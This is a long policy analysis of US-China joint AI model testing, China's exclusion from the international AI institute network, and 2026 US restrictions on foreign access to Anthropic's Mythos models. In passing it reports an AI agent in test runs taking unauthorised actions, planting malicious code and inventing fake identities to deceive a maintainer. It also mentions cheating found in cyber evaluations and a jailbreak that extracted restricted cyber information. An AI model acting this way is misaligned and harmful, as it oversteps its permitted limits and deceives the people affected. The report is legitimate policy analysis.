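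If the errors follow the usual bell curve, each source gets a weight of 1 divided by the square of its error. The weights add up:

1/s² = 1/10² + 1/5² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05

The remaining uncertainty, s, is 1/√0.05, or about 4.5 points. A joint test with an error of 3 points adds a weight of 1/3², or 0.111. This raises the total weight from 0.05 to 0.161 and reduces the uncertainty to 2.5 points.

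If a spy has already supplied a report with an error of 4, the analyst's uncertainty is 3.0 before the joint test, and the test reduces it only to 2.1. The test is equally accurate in both cases, but it removes 2 points of uncertainty in the first and 0.9 in the second.

The same arithmetic shows why the two countries' positions differ:

| What the analyst has before the joint test | Uncertainty before | Uncertainty after |
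|---|---|---|
| No evidence about this model | 10 | 2.9 |
| Public evidence | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Public evidence and a spy's report | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Public evidence and the analyst's own test of the published weights, with an error of 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

The top row roughly describes the position of a Chinese analyst considering an unreleased American model that nobody has leaked. The bottom row is closer to CAISI's position with a published Chinese model.

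The value of the extra precision depends on the decision it would inform. Suppose a government would strengthen its network defences if the rival's model scored above 65, and the analyst's estimate is 60. With an uncertainty of 4.5, there is a 13% chance that the true score is above 65. If the joint test left the estimate at 60 and cut the uncertainty to 2.5, that chance would fall to about 2%. But if the government would strengthen its defences whatever the score, the test would not affect that decision.

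The calculation also covers only one score. Testers who read the model's attempts might learn why it failed or how to get past its safeguards in a new way, which could be more useful to them than a more precise estimate.

### What if the sources share an error?

Adding the weights is correct only if the errors are independent, and two tests often share a fault. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so any test that missed the cheating could credit a model with skills it hadn't shown. The institute also found that limiting an agent's computing power changes its measured ability. If a developer's internal test and a joint test set the same low limit, both may understate the model's ability.

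In the worked example, suppose the spy's report and the joint test share a fault that accounts for 2.5 points of each one's error. The joint test then reduces the uncertainty from 3.0 to 2.4 instead of 2.1. An analyst who didn't know about the fault would claim an uncertainty of 2.1, when the actual uncertainty of their estimate was about 2.5. A second test is more useful if it uses different questions and software, even if it is no more accurate than the first.

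Planted information can make a joint test more valuable. If the rival plants a false document that makes its model look 12 points weaker, an analyst using public evidence and the spy's report will underestimate the model by an average of 6.7 points, while believing the uncertainty is only 3.0 points. An honest joint test would cut that average error to about 3.4 points. The spy's report and the test would normally differ by about 5 points, so a difference of 12 would also lead the analyst to suspect that something was wrong with one of them.

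The host could also cheat in the joint test by supplying a weakened model. If the test made the model look 12 points weaker and the spy reported honestly, the analyst's final estimate would be about 6 points too low. Analysts would therefore want to keep their other sources even if the two governments started testing together. A joint test might also help the spies, because they could use a surprising score to decide where to look.

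### Would a rival find out anyway?

The usual argument for worrying less is that China will discover most American technical secrets sooner or later. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) accepts that there is some truth in this, because Chinese researchers are skilled and secrecy may only delay discovery, but argues that even a few months' lead could be important, especially if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster.

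That reply has become stronger as the measured gap has shrunk. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) also describes China as closing the gap with the United States. If the American lead is only six months, a secret that reaches China a month early shortens that lead by a sixth.

The harm from revealing a secret depends on whether it helps China catch up. A laboratory can learn from a score how far behind it is, but not how to build a better model. A new elicitation technique could help it immediately. RAND's argument is about technical insights, so it is a strong reason to protect techniques but a weaker reason to hide scores, especially if the model will be on sale within weeks and anyone can then test it.

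A second reply is that authorised access is easier and more reliable than spying. Breaking into a well-defended company may take months and produce nothing, and a spy's report may be incomplete or false. Invited testers can schedule their tests and repeat them if a result looks odd. They also know which version they are testing, or at least which version the host says it is. So a rival's ability to steal something eventually is a poor reason to hand it over.

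But the host of a joint test can choose the model, limit the tasks and record the questions, which it can't do with a spy it hasn't noticed. A joint test also doesn't automatically reveal the developer's other projects, while an intruder might find several at once. A government weighing a joint test should compare it with what the rival could realistically obtain in the same few weeks, and how difficult that would be. By that standard, there is a strong case for withholding unreleased models and techniques, but a weak one for withholding the test scores of models that are already public.

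### What do governments learn from talks?

Talking to a rival can also produce intelligence, even if nobody tests a model. In July 2026, after the United States and China had agreed to new talks on AI safety, former American officials argued that dialogue would serve American security (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). One of them, Jeannette Chu, was the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She described talks as "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. Without talks, she warned, the United States would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

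Conversations can reveal things that model weights don't, such as which officials have influence, which risks worry them and how they would respond to an accident. They can also provide practical lessons. RAND notes that, as of January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, and suggests that American policymakers could learn from that experience. The United States can already test published Chinese models, so it may gain more from talking to the people responsible for them than from testing the models again with their help.

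Chu's argument applies equally to Beijing, which would be studying the American delegation for the same reasons. A Chinese counterintelligence officer could quote her remark about exploiting vulnerabilities when advising officials to say less. If both sides came mainly to collect information, they might repeat prepared statements and learn little. Talks are most informative when each side wants the other to know something, for instance that it takes a particular danger seriously or that a recent incident was an accident.

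## How far did security fears decide who joined the network of AI institutes?

China took part in the first international AI safety summit in 2023 but has never belonged to the Network, the group of government institutes that grew out of that summit and the next one. No official quoted in the published accounts gave spying as the reason for leaving China out, though it is an obvious explanation and British politicians were arguing about it weeks before the summit. The Network's joint tests have also relied so heavily on public material that a spy would have gained little from them.

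### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain confirmed in September 2023 that it had invited China to its AI summit, just after news broke that a researcher had been arrested in a Westminster spying case. The researcher said he was completely innocent. Foreign Secretary James Cleverly defended the invitation, saying Britain would protect its institutions, align with partners and "engage where it is in the UK's national interest" (Hughes, 2023, *China invited to Rishi Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row*).

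The Guardian reported that month that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was considering keeping Chinese officials out of half the summit because of concerns about spying. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called that reason unfounded and quoted Qin An, a Chinese cybersecurity expert, who accused Western countries of forming a "small circle" of core allies. The Guardian's story is the most direct evidence linking concerns about spying to a closed session, but it described a plan under discussion rather than an announced policy.

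In October, former prime minister Liz Truss urged Sunak to withdraw China's invitation and work with allies instead. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) explains why many in Britain were suspicious of China. The government had barred the Chinese company Huawei from the country's 5G network. In 2022, the heads of the British and American security services had jointly warned about China's growing technical capabilities. Britain and its allies had also blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for a worldwide attack on Microsoft's email software in 2021. Sunak invited China anyway, arguing that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

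On the first day of the UK AI Safety Summit, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, shared the opening stage with US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Their countries, the European Union and 26 others then agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, a commitment to work together on identifying and reducing AI risks. The public disagreements were about policy. Wu defended the open release of AI models. He also said all nations had the right to develop and use AI, and an American analyst interviewed for *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) took this as a reference to American limits on chip exports.

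On the second day, Sunak announced that "like-minded governments and AI companies" would work together to test new models before release. China was not on the list of countries, and Reuters reported that its representatives had not taken part in that day's talks. A day later, the Chinese science ministry said Wu had attended the ministerial meeting, although Britain had not listed him and he was not in the group photograph.

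Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* offers several possible explanations. Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden had said beforehand that like-minded countries would hold some sessions together, "so it might not be appropriate for China to join". Britain may have wanted to present a united front, and China did not back the testing agreement, though its ministry declined to say why. Wu was also junior to the other participants. None of these explanations involves spying. If the ministry's account is right, Britain let a Chinese official into the meeting but left him out of the photograph, which suggests it was more worried about how the meeting looked than about protecting secrets.

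### From Seoul to San Francisco

The Network began with the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), which ten countries and the European Union signed at the next summit, in Seoul, on 21 May 2024. The statement refers back to the Bletchley session on safety testing, so the Network's founders were building on an agreement that China had already declined to back.

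According to Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute*, China sent representatives to Seoul, but they did not sign the statement. It is unclear whether anyone asked them to. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, did sign a separate set of voluntary safety commitments for developers. American and Chinese officials also met that month to discuss AI risks.

In September 2024, Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced that the Network would hold its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November. They named ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was included without having signed the Seoul statement. Germany and Italy, which had signed it, took part only through the European Union.

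Raimondo described the project as coordination with "our allies and like-minded partners", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024). But she didn't rule out Chinese participation. ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco* quotes her as saying officials were still working out "who else might come in terms of scientists". She added that every country should be able to agree on preventing the use of AI in nuclear weapons and bioterrorism.

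Some Chinese experts joined parts of the San Francisco meeting, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute* (2025), though China was not a formal member of the network. The strongest words about China came from Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, who said in a recorded speech to the meeting that the Chinese Communist Party must not get to "write the rules of the road", TIME reported. He was worried about China's influence over standards rather than theft.

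In December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the group's title and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the same ten members, as does UK AISI's account of a July 2026 meeting in Seoul. Searches in early December 2026 found no later list.

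The Network added no members in its first 20 months. India announced its own counterpart to the AI safety institutes in January 2025, and the members planned to meet at India's AI summit in early 2026, but India is not listed as a member. China may still be absent partly because the Network has not expanded.

### What did the members test together?

The Network has published three joint exercises. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the material they used.

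| Exercise | Models and tests | Participants | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, on public benchmarks | The United States, Britain and Singapore ran the tests | Low |
| February 2025 | Two open-weight models, on following safety rules in ten languages | Singapore, Japan and Britain led; Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea joined | Low |
| Results in July 2025 | Open and closed models working as agents, on public tasks involving data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks | Singapore and Britain each led a part; the same nine members took part | Low to moderate |

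The Llama pilot was mainly practice in joint testing. The members recorded their procedures in detail to see how differences in method affected the results. Singapore AISI presents the findings as lessons for future exercises.

The second exercise found that a model's safeguards could hold up better in one language than in another. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that the members later agreed that evaluations should take languages and cultures into account. Mandarin was one of the ten languages tested, so a Chinese institute could have contributed a good deal.

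The third exercise came closest to being sensitive because it covered cyberattacks. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests. But the tasks came from public benchmarks, and the members again focused on method. A Chinese participant might have learned some practical tips on running agents, but the Network then published many of them.

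Neither the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) nor UK AISI's account lists the United States as a participant in the second or third exercise, and neither gives a reason. The United States was a founding member of the Network and its first chair, so a country's absence from an exercise doesn't have to mean that the others distrusted it.

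After their December 2025 meeting, even these friendly governments still listed as an open question what information evaluators should share and what they should withhold. Membership also does not by itself give an institute access to restricted models.

### Which explanation fits best?

DigiChina concluded in February 2025 that "the back story remains unclear". It is well documented that China had no official national institute when the Network first met, that it had not signed the Seoul statement, and that American and British officials described the partners they wanted as "like-minded". Any claim about which of these facts mattered most, or about unstated fears of spying, is an inference.

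The lack of a Chinese institute was a practical problem. Bodies in Beijing and Shanghai were competing to become the national one, and a foreign government that picked a partner might have picked the loser. But Elmgren and Guest point out that Kenya and Australia had no institute in November 2024 either, and both joined. The missing institute may also have been partly a result of China's exclusion, if China delayed creating one because it expected a refusal. They write that it would have been embarrassing to copy a Western model in order to join a Western-led club and then not be invited.

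China's preference for the United Nations explains less of its absence from the network. China often calls for the UN to lead on AI governance, but it also attended the AI summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. Elmgren and Guest see a "clear preference" in China for continuing to take part in Western-led meetings.

The idea of a coalition fits the evidence better because it explains why China was absent even when the model and the questions were public, and why Kenya could join without an institute or a signature. The founders also had political reasons to limit the group to friendly countries. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) recommends that the United States use the Network to extend its leadership in AI governance, and warns that adding members could weaken the small group's consensus. An American government with those aims had good reason to leave out China,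 its main competitor, whether or not it feared spies.

Some evidence also points to a fear of espionage. Elmgren and Guest's longer report, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), looks for Chinese bodies that foreign institutes could work with. It advises against Peng Cheng Lab because of its close links to the Chinese military. It also calls the country's internet censorship office an undesirable partner, especially where contact might spread technology or information with military uses. CSIS notes that institutes may face legal limits on sharing sensitive information about models. The term "like-minded" is also vague enough to cover both suspicion of spying and differences over democracy, and diplomats had little reason to be more specific.

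But if that fear had been decisive, the governments would probably have acted differently. They would have had little reason to exclude China from a test of Llama, and good reason to keep Chinese experts away from the San Francisco meeting. UK AISI would also have been less likely to meet the Beijing institute in October 2024, a month before the Network's launch. Moreover, the Network was not built to share secrets. The United States and Britain tested unreleased models together under separate arrangements, and Adan and colleagues advised against extending such access to the whole Network because the information might be too sensitive even for some core members.

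Fear of spying probably contributed to a general distrust of China and may have limited what members were willing to share with one another, but it's unlikely to have decided the membership on its own. Evidence from private discussions could overturn this judgement, because a government that excluded China on intelligence advice might never say so.

### Did a Chinese institute change the case?

In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. Its organisers presented it as China's version of an AI safety institute. DigiChina lists eight members, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry.

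*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the Association mainly represents China abroad and, unlike the American and British institutes, doesn't appear set up to test models itself. Geopolitechs described it in early 2025 as a loose network with no secretariat or executive body. Several of its members run their own safety tests, including on whether models give advice about dangerous chemicals, but Singer and colleagues say the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

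The Association's leaders say they have the government's support, and Singer and colleagues find this credible. But the Association may have limited influence over Chinese developers. When companies renewed a set of safety commitments under its name at a Shanghai conference in July 2025, DeepSeek was notably absent, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety*. The Association might therefore be unable to arrange for a foreign government to test a DeepSeek model before release.

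Foreign institutes now have a counterpart to contact. The Network still had the same ten members almost a year and a half later, so the lack of a counterpart is a weaker explanation than it was in 2024. The Network's announcements mention neither an application from the Association nor a refusal, so it is unclear which side held back. Singer and colleagues expected trouble mainly from hawkish attitudes in both countries, uncertainty about the future of the American institute, and the Trump administration's emphasis on AI's opportunities over its risks.

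A cautious security official could also object to one of the Association's members, the China Center for Information Industry Development, which has an arm that works with the military industry, including on testing services. Singer and colleagues were surprised to find the Center in the Association because it has little connection to AI safety. They suggest it may provide administrative support or represent industrial interests. A foreign institute could reduce the risk by working with a particular university or laboratory instead of sending material to the whole Association.

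### Could Chinese bodies join at a lower level?

Adan and colleagues proposed such an arrangement shortly before the San Francisco meeting. They would divide the Network into three tiers:

| Tier | What members could do | Possible Chinese role |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Vote, lead working groups and use all shared resources | None proposed |
| Associate | Join working groups and use selected resources, without a vote | The Chinese government |
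| Observer | Contribute to particular projects | Universities, laboratories or individual experts |

Core members would need strong cybersecurity because they could see everything the Network shared. Associates would see less, and observers would see only what their project required. Adan and colleagues compare associate status for China to its position at Bletchley Park, where it attended only some meetings. They name CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory among the possible observers.

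They also suggest starting with working groups that have a single task and an end date. If a project went badly, the members could let it finish and not invite the Chinese participants to the next one. A second multilingual test would suit this approach because it would use Chinese expertise and could rely on open-weight models. Singapore, which helped lead all three exercises, might be an acceptable host.

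The tiers protect only what the core members keep to themselves. DigiChina points out that all the institutions in the Association are subject to state supervision, so inviting a professor rather than an official wouldn't stop information from reaching Beijing. Core members would have to assume that the Chinese government could obtain anything they gave an observer, though that would hardly matter for an exercise like the first two.

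China might also refuse. A government that worried about the embarrassment of being turned away may not want a membership with no vote, and Adan and colleagues acknowledge that formal tiers could disappoint countries that expected more. Observer status for a university would be easier to accept, since it wouldn't commit the Chinese state to anything. But much of the analysis behind these ideas comes from a few researchers. Guest helped write the tier proposal, both studies of possible Chinese counterparts and the study of the Association, so the agreement among these papers is not independent support.

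### How does China protect its own secrets?

Chinese officials have their own reasons to be wary of joint testing. In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the American government might detain them and use them as bargaining chips. This was guidance rather than a ban, but people who went had to report their plans beforehand and tell the authorities afterwards whom they had met.

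The reported guidance is a more direct case of counterintelligence than anything American or British officials said publicly about the Network. It would also hinder joint testing. The engineers who know best how to run a Chinese model are the ones the authorities would least want to send to San Francisco, and American testers would have to assume that any who came would be questioned when they got home. Remote testing would remove the need to travel, but the engineers could still be questioned.

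Chinese officials were also weighing limits on foreign access to Chinese models in the summer of 2026, as retaliation for American threats of sanctions over distillation, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News. Kristy Loke, a researcher who studies China's AI governance, thought China might eventually reconsider letting companies publish the weights of its most advanced models, but said "the bar for doing so is high".

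A retaliatory limit would make new Chinese models harder for outsiders to examine and a joint test less one-sided, but it would not be evidence that Beijing was afraid of foreign testers.

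## Why have allied testers also been refused access?

Britain is America's closest partner in AI testing, but for several weeks in September and October 2026 its testing institute lost early access to some of the newest American models. The dispute began in June, when the American government tried to keep Anthropic's Mythos models from all foreigners because it feared rival intelligence services. By September, the government wanted to test new models before any foreign government did, including allies.

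### Britain's access and China's request

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it offered the model mainly through Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times feature reprinted in The Star. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement.

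No Chinese organisation joined Glasswing, even after it grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). That spring, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic officials for access at a closed meeting in Singapore, where the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, was hosting a track two dialogue (unofficial talks between experts from rival countries). Anthropic refused. The request alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council, and American officials told the New York Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved it (Telecomlive, *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*).

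This was an informal request for access. The published accounts don't mention an offer of joint testing, a Chinese model in exchange or any limits on how the think tank would use Mythos. Even a government that favoured joint testing might have refused. Anthropic also didn't sell its ordinary models in China, so it had reason to refuse even if it didn't suspect this visitor of spying. The claim that Beijing approved the request is plausible, since governments often know what their experts plan to say at such meetings, but it rests on unnamed American officials.

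The think tank may have had a defensive purpose. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that the latest American models might help Chinese institutions protect their networks. But they would keep such access off the agenda of official talks, and they quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who calls it "politically radioactive" in the United States. In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) described private Chinese fears of a closed American model that China could not use.

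### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two products built on the same new model. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that blocked sensitive questions about cyberattacks and biology. Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards lifted, went to a much smaller group. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the British institute, the American government and private testers had worked on attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch.

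Three days later, in a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that the order came from a fear that the models could reach intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia and help them carry out cyberattacks.

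The immediate cause seems to have been a jailbreak. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned senior officials the day before, after the company's researchers got Fable to give them restricted information about cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without the technique. Anthropic had a product to defend, but more than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter asking the government to drop the restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

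The order relied on export control law, which also applies to people inside the United States. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law can treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls to restrict a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

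The firm doesn't name the statute, but *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes the government's concern about "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the most likely basis, because it uses that phrase and provides for controls on such technologies. In practice, Anthropic needed a licence before releasing either model to a foreign person anywhere, according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026).

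Export specialists told Reuters that the order's legal basis was shaky, because customers use these models remotely and nothing is physically exported. The same objection applies to joint testing when foreign testers query a model remotely. If the law treats that access as an export, the American government could require a licence for almost any foreign test of an American model. If it doesn't, the government would have a much stronger case for controlling copies of the weights than for controlling remote tests. The government withdrew the order within three weeks, and the published accounts mention no court ruling on the question.

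Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, including Americans, because it couldn't quickly separate its users by nationality. Many people use a model through another company's product, so the developer may know which company sent a request but not who typed it. Anthropic would also have had to cut off its own foreign employees. The order applied regardless of a person's employer or purpose, so it covered British safety testers as well as Chinese intelligence officers.

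Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend asking the White House to restore British access. A source close to President Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of an exemption. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), but the order blocked that access days later. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only in September.

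### What stayed restricted after 30 June?

The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, Anthropic announced that it could again supply Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. Lutnick withdrew the directive on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

Accounts differ on whether the government lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5. Chatham House reported on 2 July that the Commerce Department had removed the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. MacCarthy and Schonander wrote twelve days later that the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still restricted Mythos 5 to approved American users.

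Both accounts could be right if the formal order ended for both models but Anthropic kept clearing Mythos users with the government. The company said at the time that it was working with officials to extend access to more organisations, including foreign ones. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC's sources said in August that the government had to approve the partners that received restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though the White House called participation voluntary. Even without an export order, then, the government could still have influenced who received Mythos 5.

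OpenAI had received a similar request. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that officials, citing security concerns, had asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first.

Companies can find this kind of request hard to refuse. RUSI points out that giving the government early access can help a company win contracts, and that a company already in trouble with Washington has little bargaining power. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year.

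The British institute tested Mythos 5 that summer even though the model was otherwise limited to selected American organisations, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Anthropic reported that the institute also carried out cyber tests of another new model, Claude Opus 5. The American government and Anthropic could evidently make exceptions for a tester they trusted.

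### The exclusion from Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the British institute. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged that it had lacked access.

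British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming more protectionist. The British government didn't criticise Anthropic publicly. Its spokesperson said the institute was still working with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the previous week, ahead of its release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

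Ticong points to the institute's earlier tests, in which researchers recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the cyber safeguards. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and created fake identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber tests and tightened its controls.

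That pause might explain a delay, but it doesn't explain why comparable American organisations received the model.

A more convincing explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the American government had tested them. The head of that White House office had reportedly helped to pause CAISI's public reports in June. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

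The request became public two days after the companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that it applied to those models too. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. The official said this was "because they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

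Such a policy could explain both cases from early September. American testers might have finished with GPT-6 Astra in time for the British to test it before launch, but not with Mythos 5.1. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) states that the White House's intervention led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. The exclusion and the request are well established. The link between them is probably real but remains an inference, since Politico reported the request more than three weeks after the launch and Anthropic declined to comment.

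The White House soon reversed its decision. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that developers could again give models to the British institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the change. He said he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026). Searches in early December found no report of another refusal or of whether the institute had tested Mythos 5.2, the next version, before its release.

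### How much of this was about spying?

The June order and the September request had different stated reasons, and other motives may have contributed to both.

| Possible motive | Evidence for it | What it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of rival intelligence services | The concern about China and Russia in Lutnick's letter | Why Britain couldn't get an exemption |
| Fear of cyber misuse | Amazon's warning about Fable; the limits on GPT-5.6 | Why a British tester was a greater risk than an American company |
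| Protecting American systems first | The official's explanation in September | Why the June order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff |
| The administration's quarrel with Anthropic | The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label | Why officials also restricted OpenAI |
| Commercial advantage | British suspicions of protectionism; the value of government contracts | Why Anthropic spent weeks negotiating access for the EU |

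Relations between the administration and Anthropic were bad. After the June order, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, boasted that his department had thrown the company "out of our building, forever". Yet Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the NSA use Mythos in operations against adversaries. Trump also objected more broadly to outside involvement, saying that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

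None of the American officials quoted in these accounts accused British testers of stealing or leaking anything. The institute's links to British intelligence could have concerned a suspicious official. The Star reports that some of the institute's roughly 100 employees came from British intelligence agencies, and that its interim director in the spring was a former senior AI officer at GCHQ, which intercepts communications. But the institute had received Mythos Preview despite those links, and it later tested Mythos 5. The best-supported explanation is that the June order applied to all foreigners, including allies, and the September request put American testing first.

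### Was restriction justified?

In *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (Seth, 2026), Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, argued that the curbs were meant to keep infrastructure safe. His case was reasonable, because a model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, and a few weeks of restricted access may give defenders time to fix the worst flaws. Each additional organisation with access also creates another chance of a leak, as the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview through a contractor showed. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the British institute, told the Guardian that AI companies couldn't stop an adversary country from stealing their models.

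These are good reasons to limit general access for a while, but weaker reasons to exclude a small group of known testers who report the flaws they find. If the American government wanted a head start, it could have tested first and then given the British a guaranteed testing period before launch. RUSI sees good arguments for giving vetted experts different levels of access, but asks who sets the levels, by what published criteria, and how an excluded organisation can appeal.

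Excluding the British institute may also have made the tests less thorough. The Star puts the institute's government funding at £360 million (about $480 million), compared with about $10 million for CAISI in 2026. The British figure isn't for a single year, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the British institute is clearly larger and better funded. Chatham House argues that restricting foreign institutes and allies weakens the evidence and cooperation needed in a crisis, without making the United States better prepared.

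The uncertainty could also damage relations with allies. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) describes Washington as deciding on access "on the fly" just as it was trying to persuade other countries to rely on American technology. The University of Surrey researchers compare the situation to satellite navigation, where Europe funded its own system, Galileo, because the United States might cut off GPS. They warn that unexplained limits on AI could lead to similar duplication, and recommend that governments negotiate guaranteed access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts.

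A law requiring developers to allow tests would help only partly. The British institute has no regulatory powers and depends on developers' cooperation. The EU's AI Office can demand access to general-purpose models under the AI Act. But if Washington banned foreign access again, an American company might have to break American law to comply with a European demand.

China rebuked Anthropic in late August as officials prepared for talks with the United States, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Two weeks later, the Chinese foreign ministry criticized Amodei's call for Washington to curb China's AI capabilities, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The second complaint was not about the refusal in Singapore, but it would make Anthropic a difficult host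 for Chinese testers.

If the June order were still in force, the US government would have to license Chinese testers before it could test Fable 5 or Mythos 5 jointly with China. Chinese officials would also have good reason to doubt that the permission would last, because Britain lost and regained its access within six weeks.

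## What do Cold War inspections and laboratory exchanges show?

Rival governments have let each other's specialists measure nuclear explosions, tour weapons laboratories and search chemical plants. Some of these visits seem to have given away little that the host wanted to protect. But American intelligence used UN inspections in Iraq to spy, and exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories collapsed over espionage, though nobody has proved that the spying happened through the exchanges. How well the host could protect itself depended largely on how much control it had over the visitors' equipment.

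| Case | Shared | Protected | Known or alleged leaks | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Access to each side's test site and the size of one explosion there | Weapon designs | None that participants describe | Ratification of a test treaty in 1990 |
| Locks on nuclear weapons, early 1960s | The basic design of a coded lock | How the weapons worked | None reported | No similar transfer to China or Pakistan |
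| US-China laboratory exchanges, 1990s | Visits, methods of guarding nuclear material | Classified research | Theft of American warhead information, with no proven link to the exchanges | The end of the programme in 1999 |
| UN inspections in Iraq, 1991 to 1998 | Access to suspected weapons sites | Very little by agreement | American eavesdropping through the inspections | Almost four years without inspectors |
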